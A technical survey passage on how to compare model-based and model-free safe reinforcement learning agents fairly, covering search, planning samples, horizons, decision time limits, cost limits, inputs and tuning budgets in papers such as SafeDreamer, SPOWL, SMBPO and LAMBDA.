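A policy-only run can mean training the agent with search and switching search off for the final evaluation, or training it without search from the beginning. Hamrick and colleagues measured the difference in results using versions of MuZero on eight tasks that included Atari games, Go and simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full agent gets 100%.

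| Where MuZero uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; it looks one step ahead when learning | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Both uses during training | 90.3% |
| Both uses during training, and at evaluation | 100% |

Switching off the search after training lowered performance by about 10 percentage points, whereas leaving it out of training as well lowered it by more than 50. A researcher who ran only the first test might conclude that search hardly matters, even though the policy had already benefited from it during training. The first test is suited to deciding whether to deploy the agent without search, but the second is necessary to find out whether the agent needed search to learn. In a safe agent, the second test also affects cumulative cost, because the search chooses the actions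 the agent tries during training.

Search can also make an agent perform worse. Chang and colleagues tested TD-MPC2, which normally plans, and MR.Q, which learns a world model but normally doesn't plan with it. They ran both agents with and without the same search procedure. Search improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 DeepMind Control tasks but on only one of five Gym tasks. It made MR.Q worse on 16 of the 17 tasks, although MR.Q's world model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's.

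The likely cause is again a mismatch between the search, which collects the data, and the critics, which learn the value of actions the policy would choose. Using search to compute the critics' targets would remove the mismatch but require about 256 times as many searches at the default settings. Critics trained on the mismatched data tended to be too optimistic, and the search favored the actions they overrated. When Chang and colleagues trained ten critics and used the lowest estimate, MR.Q with search beat all the other agents on three of four benchmarks. Whether search helps therefore depends on whether the critics suit it. A cost critic that underestimates danger could mislead a safe agent's search in the same way.

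### SafeDreamer and SPOWL with and without search

SafeDreamer's variants allow a comparison within one agent. Neither search nor background planning won everywhere:

- On SafetyPointButton1, the simplest search variant earned more reward than the background variant. Huang and colleagues suggest that search helped it respond to the moving obstacles.
- On SafetyPointPush1, the background variant learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly. The search variants had trouble finding this trick, possibly because they tried too few sequences or looked too short a distance ahead.

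However, the variants differ in more than their use of search. The background variant trains a policy to earn reward and avoid cost, while the search variants train a policy on reward alone and rely on the search for safety. The two kinds of variant also update the multiplier λ differently. A fairer control would be a policy trained on both reward and cost, with only the search added or removed. Switching off the search in the existing search variants wouldn't be a fair control, because it would leave a policy that had never learned to avoid cost.

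SPOWL comes closer to this. It trains a safe policy and also plans three actions ahead. It uses the planned action only if its critics predict at least as much reward as for the policy's action, and no more cost. Latyshev and colleagues compared this switching agent with one that always follows its policy and one that always follows its plan.

Planning alone did well on PointGoal1, where the robot's movement is simple and the world model learns quickly. But unsafe transitions were rare in the data, so the model took longer to learn about costs, which raised the planning agent's cost rate. On DoggoGoal1, which has a four-legged robot, the policy learned much faster, and planning caught up only near the end of training. Planning had a lower cost rate early on, mainly because the robot couldn't yet control its body well enough to go anywhere.

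Switching generally did better than either method alone, with more than 60% of the actions coming from the planner. On PointPush1 it did much better than both. A hybrid agent should therefore be compared with a planner-only version as well as a policy-only one, because always planning might do worse than either the hybrid or the policy alone.

On the Push task, planning lowered SPOWL's cost rate, while SafeDreamer's search missed the best strategy. This may be because SPOWL's search includes sequences suggested by its policy, whereas SafeDreamer's does not when its inputs are camera images. Even if SafeDreamer's policy had already discovered the wedging trick, its search could not have used it. It is therefore worth reporting how many candidates the policy suggested, as well as the total number.

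### Where extra planning samples stop helping

If an agent's performance has levelled off at 100 samples, giving it 500 wastes computation, and giving a rival planner only 100 does no harm. Researchers can find where performance levels off by evaluating the same trained agent with different numbers of samples.

Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, did this with TD-MPC2, cutting its usual 512 samples to 64 without retraining it. The results varied widely between benchmarks:

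| Benchmark | 512 samples | 64 samples | No search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, average return | 820 | 639 | 560 |
| Meta-World (robot arm), success rate | 84% | 85% | 82% |
| MyoSuite (simulated muscles), success rate | 40% | 24% | 18% |
| ManiSkill2 (robot arm), success rate | 65% | 63% | 48% |

On Meta-World, even removing the search made little difference, so its tasks are of little use for measuring the value of planning samples. On DeepMind Control, most of the benefit of search disappeared with the smaller number of samples. The differences on MyoSuite and ManiSkill2 are less certain, because the results varied greatly between tasks and each task had only three runs.

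Returns can also fall as the search grows. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero with between 10 and 150 simulations per decision, depending on the task, then evaluated the agents with up to 625. More search improved scores slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban but lowered them on a simplified version of Pac-Man. Across tasks, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points below the score with the usual search. Extra simulations during training generally helped, but too many lowered performance in several environments.

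A better world model would only partly solve this problem. When the agents searched in the real simulator, 25 or more simulations typically improved their scores by only about 2 percentage points. The exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where they got more than double the usual score, but the simulator also gave the agents hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. The perfect-simulator planner in the SafeDreamer experiments could have a similar advantage on camera tasks, because the simulator includes the positions of obstacles that the robot can't see.

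None of these experiments had a cost limit. A search that must first find safe sequences may need more samples than one that only maximises reward, and cost may level off at a different sample count from reward. A comparison of safe planners should therefore show both reward and cost at several settings, such as 0, 50, 150, 500 and 1,000 samples. Unequal sample counts don't matter much if both planners have stopped improving with more samples, but if one is still improving, its result partly reflects its smaller search.

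### When the horizon is too short

Adding samples can't help a planner detect a danger beyond its horizon. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is too close to stop, so every possible action leads to a collision. They call such a state irrecoverable. To avoid it, the agent has to look ahead at least as far as the time it takes to brake.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. A planner that makes 20 decisions per second with a horizon of 15 decisions looks only 0.75 seconds ahead, so it first predicts a collision from about 15 metres away, when it is too late to avoid it. The planner would need a horizon of about 50 decisions, or a cost critic that had learned to recognise the danger earlier.

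A longer horizon takes more computation and lets the world model's errors accumulate. A cost critic can estimate costs beyond the horizon, but its estimates may be wrong, especially early in training. Latyshev and colleagues tested planners with and without the critic, rejecting any sequence with a predicted cost above a fixed threshold.

Without the critic, the planner added up the predicted costs over its three-step horizon and often detected danger too late. A threshold of 1 would still allow one violation every three steps, or about 70 in a 200-step episode. Only extremely small thresholds kept the agent safe, and they greatly reduced its reward. With the critic, the predicted costs were very high at first because the policy was still unsafe. The planner therefore rejected so many sequences that the agent hardly explored, and its performance improved only once the predictions had fallen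 below the threshold.

SPOWL uses a threshold that changes as its policy learns, rather than a fixed number. It calculates the average predicted reward and cost of the sequences the policy suggests, then looks for sequences that are at least as good on both.

A researcher who gives two planners the same horizon may need to retune their cost thresholds. A shared horizon may also be unfair, since a planner with a good critic can work well with three steps while one without a critic may need many more. One solution is to run each planner at both a shared horizon and the horizon that suits it best. If the ranking changes, the paper should report both results, because the shared-horizon result is more useful for comparing the searches and the best-horizon result is more useful for choosing an agent.

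### Limiting the time per decision

A time limit on choosing each action makes it possible to compare agents that plan with agents that don't. Each agent can use the time in any way, such as running a large policy network, ranking several actions with a critic, or searching. The limit should come from the application. For example, a robot may have to choose a new action every 20 milliseconds.

Goh and colleagues measured the average time per step on DeepMind Control, including simulator time. The returns for DreamerV3 and SAC come from an earlier study.

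| Agent | Average return | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, 512 samples | 820 | 27.3 ms |
| TD-MPC2, 64 samples | 639 | 26.9 ms |
| DreamerV3, which plans in the background | 735 | 3.2 ms |
| SAC | 631 | 2.0 ms |
| TD-MPC2's policy without search | 560 | 1.9 ms |
| A policy trained to imitate TD-MPC2's planner | 623 | 1.6 ms |

Without a time limit, TD-MPC2 has the highest return. With a limit of 5 milliseconds, it has to act without search, and its own policy has the lowest return in the table. The imitation policy recovers some of the lost return but scores below DreamerV3. These averages are uncertain enough that the order of the last few agents could easily change, but the example shows how a time limit can reverse a result.

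Cutting the number of samples by a factor of eight saved almost no time. A GPU can evaluate many sequences at once, and most of the delay came from fixed overhead. Two planners that use the same number of samples or world-model steps can therefore still run at different speeds. The iterations of a search and the steps within each sequence have to run one after another, so reducing their number is more likely to make the planner faster. On a small onboard computer that can't evaluate hundreds of sequences in parallel, cutting the samples might save much more time.

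The choice of search method also affects speed. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) compared two planners with the same world model on a robot-arm task. iLQR, which repeatedly approximates the model around its current plan and calculates an improvement, succeeded 83.5% of the time and took 426 milliseconds per step. A cross-entropy planner, which samples sequences much as SafeDreamer does, succeeded only 57% of the time but took 67 milliseconds. A limit of 100 milliseconds per step would exclude iLQR as tested.

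An agent's average decision time can be within a deadline even when some of its decisions miss it. Goh and colleagues built an agent that usually follows a fast imitation policy and searches only when the situation looks unfamiliar. One version kept 96% of TD-MPC2's return while averaging 6.5 milliseconds per step. But each search took about 26 milliseconds, so the agent would miss a 20-millisecond deadline whenever it searched, which was on 18% of steps in normal conditions and 45% when the researchers disturbed the robot. In a safe agent, the missed deadlines might come when a quick response matters most. A paper should report the slowest decision times, or at least a high percentile, as well as the average.

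Time per decision is simple to measure. *Slot-MPC* (2026), for example, reports how long one planning step takes for several methods on the same GPU, which it names. The main text by Latyshev and colleagues gives SPOWL's planning horizon but not the number of candidates or the time per decision, so a reader can't tell whether the agent could control a robot in real time.

To claim that planners run in real time, the researcher should reduce each planner's search until even its slow decisions meet the time limit on the intended hardware. Agents that will have to learn on the robot should also train under that limit. If they train in a simulator that can pause while they plan, they can use a long search during training, and only the final evaluation needs the limit.

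## Matching cost limits, inputs and tuning effort

Two agents can have the same network sizes, gradient steps and decision times and still face different problems. One may have a stricter cost limit, more predictable sensor readings, or a rule for recognizing danger that the other has to learn from its own collisions. One may also have had more tuning runs. Matching computation doesn't remove these differences, and any of them can change which agent looks safer.

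### How the limit changes a baseline's score

The usual limit in Safety Gym is 25 unsafe steps per episode. Huang and colleagues lowered it to 2 for the agents they compared with SafeDreamer, to test them under a strict limit. They trained SafeDreamer with a limit of 2 when it used camera images and 0 when it used sensor readings. With images, its learned cost model predicts small positive costs even in safe states, so a limit of 0 could make the planner reject every action sequence. With sensor readings, a limit of 0 is workable because SafeDreamer calculates the cost from the readings that its world model reconstructs.

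Latyshev and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian at both limits on seven tasks, for 5 million environment steps each:

| Task | Reward, limit 2 | Reward, limit 25 | Final cost, limit 2 | Final cost, limit 25 | Cost rate, limit 2 | Cost rate, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| PointPush1 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 33.5 | 24.2 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
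| PointButton1 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 43.7 | 33.6 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| CarGoal1 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 7.5 | 30.5 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.8 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0 | 23.6 | 0.022 | 0.064 |

They conclude that PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 was the worst agent for both reward and safety. Lowering the limit from 25 to 2 clearly hurt its reward, but the evidence on safety is mixed. Its final cost was higher on three tasks and lower on four, and its cost rate was lower on six. On PointGoal1, it accumulated a cost of about 111,000 during training, compared with about 180,000 at a limit of 25. It met the limit of 2 only on DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, where it earned almost no reward.

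The update rule for the multiplier λ helps explain the loss of reward. In the earlier example, with a limit of 25, a cycle with a cost of 45 per episode raised λ by 0.7, and a single cycle at zero cost would bring it back down. With a limit of 2, the same cycle raises λ by about 1.5, but each cycle at zero cost lowers it by only 0.07, so the agent needs more than 20 zero-cost cycles to undo the increase. Adam changes the size of these steps but keeps much of the asymmetry. With a limit of 0, λ can never fall, which *SB-TRPO* gives as a reason why Lagrangian agents do badly under a strict limit.

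*SB-TRPO* introduces a model-free agent for tasks where any violation is unacceptable, and compares it with baselines at limits of 0 and 15. It reports the share of episodes without any violation, and a "safe reward" that counts every other episode as zero. On the harder version of the Point robot's goal task, the choice of limit changed the result considerably:

| Agent | Limit | Safe reward | Episodes without a violation |
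|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | None to set | 1.6 | 68% |
| RCPO | 0 | −0.01 | 85% |
| RCPO | 15 | 1.0 | 71% |
| C-TRPO | 0 | −2.2 | 88% |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 1.2 | 66% |

At a cost limit of 0, the baselines look safe but perform poorly on the task. At 15, they come close to SB-TRPO on both safety and task performance. But a looser limit isn't always better. On a swimming task with a speed limit, CPO completed 99% of episodes without a violation at a cost limit of 0 and almost none at 15, because it used up the violations it was allowed.

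### The limit for training and the limit for judging

*SB-TRPO* argues that a positive cost limit confuses the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. One way to avoid this is to use two limits. The evaluation limit comes from the application and has to be the same for every agent. The designer sets the training limit, and the best value may differ between agents. An agent that tends to overshoot its training limit might need one of 10 to finish below an evaluation limit of 25.

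By this standard, it was reasonable to train SafeDreamer with a limit of 0, but the training limit should also have been tuned for the baselines. A single run with a training limit of 2 shows how an agent performs with that setting, but it may not produce the agent's best policy at a cost of 2 or any other cost.

Training limits can also differ without anyone noticing. Jayant and Bhatnagar gave all their agents a nominal cost limit of 18 per 750-step episode. Their own agent, MBPPO-Lagrangian, multiplies this limit by a factor β before comparing it with the cost of an 80-step imagined rollout. A β of about 0.1 would account for the rollout being shorter than an episode, but they found that it led to violations because the world model also makes errors. Their settings list a β of 0.02, which makes the rollout limit 0.36. After accounting for discounting, a policy that incurs cost at a steady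 rate and exactly meets this limit would have a cost of about 5 per episode.

MBPPO-Lagrangian therefore had a limit of about 5 in its model, while PPO-Lagrangian had a limit of 18 in the environment. Part of this difference only offsets the model's errors, but some of the 60% reduction in violations could come from the lower limit. Running PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 5 would help to settle this. In the same comparison, safe-LOOP's planner kept its original limit of 0.

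The factor matters even more in the SafeDreamer experiments, where Huang and colleagues list the same β of 0.02 for MBPPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 2. If the rollouts were also 80 steps long, the agent's target was a cost of about 0.7 per 1,000-step episode. They observed that the agent's reward stopped rising once its cost became fairly low, as we'd expect with such a strict target.

It is better to train both agents at several cost limits, such as 0, 2, 10 and 25, and plot reward against the cost each policy actually incurs, so that readers can compare rewards at the same measured cost. Model-based agents also face a trade-off between reward and cost. When Huang and colleagues varied the limit for SafeDreamer's background variant, lower limits brought its cost closer to zero but tended to reduce its reward.

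Using one limit can even change which agent appears to earn more. On PointGoal1, Latyshev and colleagues measured a reward of 12.0 and a cost of 10.3 for SafeDreamer. It earned more than PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 and less than PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25, though the results varied enough between runs that neither gap is certain. (SPOWL earned 26.9 at a cost of 1.5, so it comes out ahead whichever limit PPO-Lagrangian uses.)

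SMBPO has no cost limit, but researchers can vary its penalty for unsafe states instead. Thomas and colleagues found that larger penalties substantially reduced violations but slowed the growth in reward.

### Knowing in advance what is unsafe

SMBPO also has information that the competing model-free methods can't use. The engineer gives it a function that returns whether any given state is unsafe. The function doesn't identify irrecoverable states, so SMBPO still has to learn those from its world model. But when the model predicts that a robot will fall over, the function labels the fall correctly even if the robot has never fallen that way.

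A model-free agent gains little from the same function, because the environment already labels every state it visits and it has no model to generate others. Thomas and colleagues count this as an advantage of model-based learning. In many applications it is one, because an engineer usually knows, for example, that a car shouldn't drive on the wrong side of the road.

Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that SMBPO needs this information in advance. But their own algorithm appears to need a similar rule for computing cost, because its world model predicts only the next state and the algorithm then evaluates the cost function on imagined states. SafeDreamer also needs such a rule when its inputs are sensor readings, because it then calculates cost from the reconstructed observation.

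Giving the model-based agent the rule is fair if the claim is that a world model lets an engineer make use of safety knowledge. But if the agent is said to learn about danger from less experience, it should have to learn the rule as well. For SMBPO, the control would replace the engineer's function with a network trained to recognize unsafe states from the agent's own data. The network might miss some violations because they are rare in that data. Comparing the two versions would show how much the engineer's knowledge helped.

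### Altered observations and tasks

Several papers on model-based agents also change the benchmark, mostly by altering what the robot observes:

| Paper | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jayant and Bhatnagar | 15 hazards instead of 10, 750-step episodes and a limit of 18 | Makes the task harder for every agent |
| Jayant and Bhatnagar | State representation altered to make it easier to model | Favors agents with a world model |
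| Thomas and colleagues | Contact forces removed from the Ant and Humanoid observations | Favors agents with a world model |
| Thomas and colleagues | Reward for staying upright removed | Stops the reward from also teaching safety |
| Huang and colleagues | State representation altered, and a rear camera view added | Favors agents with a world model, especially planners |

These papers describe the changes as part of the tasks, so they apparently applied to the baselines too. Huang and colleagues state that all their experiments used identical settings. But a change applied to every agent can still favor one of them. Thomas and colleagues removed contact forces because they jump when a foot hits the ground, which makes them hard to predict. A model-free policy doesn't have to predict these forces and might use them to keep its balance, so removing them makes the task easier for the model-based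 agent and may deprive the others of useful information.

The extra hazards and shorter episodes don't obviously favor either kind of agent, but they make scores incomparable with those from the standard task, so Jayant and Bhatnagar had to rerun PPO-Lagrangian instead of copying a published result. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also used modified Safety Gym tasks, which it adopted from an earlier paper to speed up training.

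A researcher can measure the effect of altered observations by running each agent with both the original and the altered observations. If the model-based agent outperforms the model-free agent only with the altered observations, its advantage depends on an engineer redesigning the inputs for each new robot. Latyshev and colleagues similarly criticize MBPPO-Lagrangian for relying on manually generated lidar (distance sensor) readings, which may make it hard to use on other benchmarks.

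Giving every agent the standard inputs can also be unfair to an agent built for different ones. Latyshev and colleagues used sensor readings throughout, although SafeDreamer's strongest results are on camera images. On AntGoal1, SafeDreamer couldn't start collecting data, because its code needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the task can end sooner. Its near-zero reward there reflects this software limitation and is little evidence of whether a world model helps.

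### Action repeat

In the SafeDreamer experiments, SafeDreamer, LAMBDA and Safe SLAC all repeated each action for four environment steps. Huang and colleagues raised Safe SLAC's repeat from 2 to 4 based on how well 4 had worked for the other two on camera images. The settings for the model-free agents don't list an action repeat, so those agents presumably chose a new action at every step.

Repeating actions can make learning easier. A random action that lasts four steps moves the robot further than four random actions that partly cancel out, and the agent makes fewer decisions per episode. Repeating actions also makes the robot slower to react, since if it enters a hazard just after a decision, it can't change course for up to three more steps.

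Action repeat also changes how heavily an agent discounts distant events, because discounting normally applies once per decision. SafeDreamer's discount factor is 0.997, so a collision 200 environment steps (50 decisions) away keeps 0.997⁵⁰, or about 86%, of its weight. PPO-Lagrangian's is 0.99, and if it decides at every step, the same collision keeps only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. SafeDreamer therefore has a much stronger incentive to avoid distant collisions, regardless of the quality of its world model.

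In a fair comparison, every agent is tested with the same few values of action repeat, such as 1, 2 and 4, and the discount factor is adjusted to match. The code must add up the costs of all repeated steps. If it records only the last step's cost, an agent that repeats each action four times could appear up to four times safer than it is.

### Data collected before training

Model-based agents often start by collecting data with a random policy to train the world model on. SMBPO and SafeDreamer both do this, and Safe SLAC's settings specify 60,000 warm-up steps. If a random policy had a cost rate of 0.05, those steps would add 3,000 to the cumulative cost before training began. Jayant and Bhatnagar criticize an earlier model-based method for collecting many random episodes, which would be risky on a real robot.

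These steps and their cost should count toward the agent's totals, as with any pretraining. If the data came from another source, such as a human operator, every agent should have access to it. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) gave all its agents the same 40 samples of reward and safety in a Safety Gym experiment. The paper's own agent, SPO-LF, then took no unsafe actions, while CPO and two Lagrangian agents took some as they learned.

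But the same amount of data was more useful to SPO-LF, which divided the environment into a 50 × 50 grid and estimated safety from a few features, such as the distance to the nearest hazard. Forty samples can substantially improve a model that simple, but they can barely begin to train a neural network. The result therefore shows the value of SPO-LF's built-in structure as much as that of its learning method.

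### How much tuning each agent received

Researchers have an incentive to tune their own agent more carefully than the baselines. Thomas and colleagues published enough detail to check this for SMBPO, and they ran more tuning trials for the model-free baselines than for their own agent. All four baselines have two safety settings, which control how far ahead the agent looks for danger and how much predicted risk it accepts. Thomas and colleagues tuned these settings on Recovery RL, trying three values for each, then used the chosen values for all four baselines. They also tried four penalty weights for each of the other three. If they tested every combination of the two safety settings, they ran 9 + 3 × 4 = 21 combinations per task. For SMBPO, they tried rollouts of 5 and 10 steps and used 10 on every task.

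The baselines may still have been poorly tuned. Three of them used safety settings chosen for a different agent. Their penalty weights could be 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and in 8 of 12 cases the selected value was 1 or 1,000, at the edge of the range, so a better value may lie outside it. The best weight for the plain Lagrangian agent was 1,000 on two tasks and 1 on the other two, so a single default would have been a poor choice for at least two of the four.

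SMBPO needed little tuning partly because it calculates its penalty from observed rewards, which is a real advantage. But it also inherited many design choices from MBPO, which Janner and colleagues had already developed on similar Gym tasks, and the count of SMBPO's tuning effort doesn't include that earlier work.

Default settings can be unfair for a similar reason. *SB-TRPO* ran its baselines with their library's defaults, changing only the cost limit, which it set to 0 instead of the 25 usual for these tasks. For its own agent, it searched over the one new setting. The agent's performance was not very sensitive to that setting, but the baselines might have improved with a different learning rate or starting value for λ.

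### How tuning changes rankings

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that hyperparameter settings can greatly affect both an agent's final performance and how quickly it learns. Settings that do well on the random seeds used for tuning may do worse on others, so the paper recommends using separate seeds for tuning and testing. Automated searches often found better settings than hand-tuning and used less computation.

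Separate seeds matter because the best score in a search is partly luck. Suppose several settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The best of 2 scores will be about 0.6 standard errors too high on average, the best of 9 about 1.5, and the best of 50 about 2.2. If researchers report these scores directly, the agent with more tuning trials gets a larger unearned advantage. Measured costs have the same problem, since a search for safe settings will favor those that happened to have few collisions.

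*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends a two-stage process in which researchers search over the settings and then rerun the chosen ones with new seeds. It describes this as much better than tuning in a single stage or by hand, both of which are common. It also says that no procedure guarantees a perfectly fair comparison, so researchers must be able to justify their choices.

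The number of tuning trials can also affect how algorithms rank. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared smaller searches with a full budget of 200 trials per algorithm and dataset. On discrete control tasks, the ranking of algorithms approached the full-budget ranking over the first 10 to 25 trials. On continuous control tasks, which are closer to Safety Gym, rankings still depended on the budget after scores had started to level off. A researcher can therefore find a good setting for each agent before knowing which agent is better. The paper suggests 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise.

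By that standard, SMBPO's 2 trials and the baselines' 4 to 9 are too few for a reliable ranking. More tuning is less likely to erase SMBPO's large reduction in violations than to erase a small difference in reward. Running 25 trials of SMBPO at up to 72 hours each could take 75 days on one GPU for a single task, which helps explain why thorough searches are rare.

### A tuning budget that counts violations

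In safe reinforcement learning, each trial can also cause harm. An agent that has few violations in its final run may have needed dozens of dangerous runs to find its settings. A fair procedure has to include them:

1. Before any runs, fix the evaluation limit and decide which settings to search for each agent. These should include the training limit, action repeat and the learning rate for λ.
2. Give each agent the same number of trials, ideally at least 25, with the same number of environment steps per trial. For a claim about computation, equalize the total computation of the search instead.
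3. Choose the setting with the highest reward among those that meet the evaluation limit.
4. Run that setting again with new seeds and report only the new results, even if the agent now exceeds the limit.
5. Report the cumulative cost of the trials next to the cumulative cost of a final run.

Jayant and Bhatnagar's results show how much the last step could matter. By the earlier estimate, PPO-Lagrangian takes about 48,000 unsafe steps in a full run and MBPPO-Lagrangian about 19,000. But if MBPPO-Lagrangian needed 25 trials before its final run and PPO-Lagrangian worked with its default settings, MBPPO-Lagrangian would take about 500,000 unsafe steps in total, roughly ten times as many as PPO-Lagrangian.

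A team that tunes only in a simulator should still report these violations, because another team might not have a simulator accurate enough for the settings to transfer.

If the tuning has to happen on the robot, it makes more sense to allow each agent the same total number of unsafe steps than the same number of trials. A budget of 1.2 million unsafe steps would allow 25 trials of PPO-Lagrangian or about 62 of MBPPO-Lagrangian. Giving MBPPO-Lagrangian more trials would be fair because it learns more safely, as long as the final results come from new seeds.

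## What published safe-RL papers held equal, and what they found

Six papers from 2021 to 2025 compared model-based safe agents with model-free ones in different ways. Earlier sections described four of the model-based agents: SMBPO, MBPPO-Lagrangian, SafeDreamer and SPOWL. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) introduced CMBPO, which trains the model-free algorithm CPO partly on imagined data. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which learns from camera images and also plans in the background.

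The table compares each agent with its model-free baselines, except in the entries for SafeDreamer's image tasks, which compare it with other model-based agents. "Unreported" means that the paper doesn't give the amount for both sides. Model-free agents use no planning samples or imagined data, so entries in that column can't be "matched" and are "unmatched" if the paper gives the model-based agent's amount.

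| Agent | Environment steps | Network size | Gradient steps | Planning samples or imagined data | Cost limit | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMBPO | Unmatched | Unreported | Unreported | Unmatched | Matched (10) | Unreported |
| SMBPO | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Unmatched (penalty instead of a limit) | Unreported |
| LAMBDA | Matched for final scores, unmatched for learning curves | Unreported | Unreported | Unmatched | Matched (25) | Unreported |
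| MBPPO-Lagrangian | Unmatched for violations | Matched for policy and critics, unmatched in total | Unreported | Unreported | Matched in name (18), unmatched in the model | Unmatched |
| SafeDreamer | Matched on image tasks | Unmatched | Unreported | Unmatched | Matched on image tasks (2), unmatched on sensor tasks | Unreported |
| SPOWL | Matched | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Unmatched | Unreported |

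None of the papers reports gradient steps for both kinds of agent, and only the MBPPO-Lagrangian paper reports running times for both. Several papers describe their own agent in detail but not the baselines. For example, As and colleagues report that LAMBDA takes 100 gradient steps per episode and trains on 12 million imagined transitions in those steps, or 12,000 for each environment step. A million environment steps take about 18 hours on one GPU, and about 14 of those hours go to gradient steps. The paper gives no such figures for PPO-Lagrangian or CPO.

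### Reaching the same reward in fewer steps

CMBPO had the largest saving in environment steps, matching the final performance of the model-free agents with 10 to 20 times fewer steps. Zanger and colleagues tested it on three tasks: a four-legged robot that has to stay away from walls it could knock over, a two-legged robot that mustn't run too close to a moving object, and a four-legged robot that runs in a circle inside a safe corridor.

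CMBPO decides how far to trust its world model by measuring how much the seven networks in its ensemble disagree. Imagined rollouts stop when the accumulated disagreement becomes too large. The agent also adjusts the share α of real data in its training batches so that

(1 − α) × average disagreement ≤ a fixed limit

The limit is set at the start of training. If the agent starts with 40% real data and the disagreement later doubles, that share has to rise to 70%. How often the agent reuses real data therefore changes during the run, so a no-model control for CMBPO can't copy a single setting for it.

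The comparison has weaknesses. CMBPO had four runs per task and the baselines had two. Zanger and colleagues also gave CMBPO the cost function, so its model didn't have to learn what was unsafe. In early tests on Safety Gym, CMBPO did poorly, which they attribute to information hidden from the robot and strong correlations between the state variables. The saving of 10 to 20 times therefore applies to tasks where the agent observes nearly everything it needs.

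The reduction in environment steps was smaller on Safety Gym itself. Jayant and Bhatnagar ran MBPPO-Lagrangian eight times on each of two tasks, in which the Point and Car robots have to reach goals. It reached PPO-Lagrangian's final reward in 450,000 environment steps, while PPO-Lagrangian needed about 2 million. Jayant and Bhatnagar describe their agent as three to four times more sample-efficient.

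### What LAMBDA's baselines could see

Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks, with five runs each. LAMBDA received 64 × 64 pixel images from the robot's point of view. For the baselines, the researchers followed the protocol of Ray and colleagues, who gave agents sensor readings, including a simulated lidar that can detect objects behind other objects.

LAMBDA, the model-based agent, had the harder inputs. On PointPush1, the robot has to push a box that hid the goal from LAMBDA's camera during the push, and LAMBDA earned a reward of only 0.3. When the researchers made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. Its failure on the original task is therefore weak evidence against world models, and its successes elsewhere are more impressive than they would be with equal inputs.

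The paper gives the baselines more steps in its learning curves than in its final scores. The final scores compare all agents after 1 million steps on three tasks and 2 million on the other three. The learning curves plot LAMBDA against horizontal lines that mark the baselines' performance after 10 million steps, or 100 million on DoggoGoal1. The scores show which agent is better after limited experience, and the lines show roughly what the model-free agents can eventually reach.

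To average scores across tasks, As and colleagues divided each reward by unconstrained PPO's reward on the same task. This gives DoggoGoal1 a lot of weight, because unconstrained PPO must have scored only about 1.09 there (LAMBDA's reward of 5.87 divided by its normalized score of 5.40).

| Agent | Average normalized reward, six tasks | Average without DoggoGoal1 | Tasks within the cost limit | Average normalized cost rate |
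|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | 1.53 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.47 |
| CPO | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.64 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.01 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.41 |

TRPO is a predecessor of PPO that also limits how far each update can change the policy. Without DoggoGoal1, LAMBDA's average reward falls by half, to below CPO's, though CPO broke the cost limit on every task. LAMBDA's average is still more than four times PPO-Lagrangian's, and LAMBDA was the only agent to meet the limit on all six tasks. These results are strong evidence that LAMBDA learns a better safe policy from 1 or 2 million steps, but the last column shows that it wasn't safer during training.

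### Fewer violations in total, but often more per step

A model-based agent can cause less harm in total by learning sooner, even if each of its steps is more dangerous.

Jayant and Bhatnagar report about 60% fewer violations for MBPPO-Lagrangian than for PPO-Lagrangian, but they counted each agent's violations only until it converged. MBPPO-Lagrangian had about 40% of the violations in about 22% of the steps, which is about 1.8 times as many violations per step. Its lower total therefore appears to come from training for fewer steps.

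Zanger and colleagues also measured the total cost each agent accumulated before it had a policy that met the limit and earned a given reward. On the task with the walls, CMBPO accumulated a cost of 18,000, compared with 385,000 to 527,000 for the safe baselines. The gap was much smaller on the task with the moving object, where CMBPO accumulated 58,000 and CPO 100,000. CMBPO's cost rates in the table are estimates that assume the overall saving of 10 to 20 times applied to each task.

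| Comparison | Environment steps | Total cost | Cost rate relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, until convergence | About 4.4 times fewer | About 2.5 times lower | About 1.8 times |
| CMBPO and CPO, moving object | 10 to 20 times fewer | 1.7 times lower | About 6 to 12 times |
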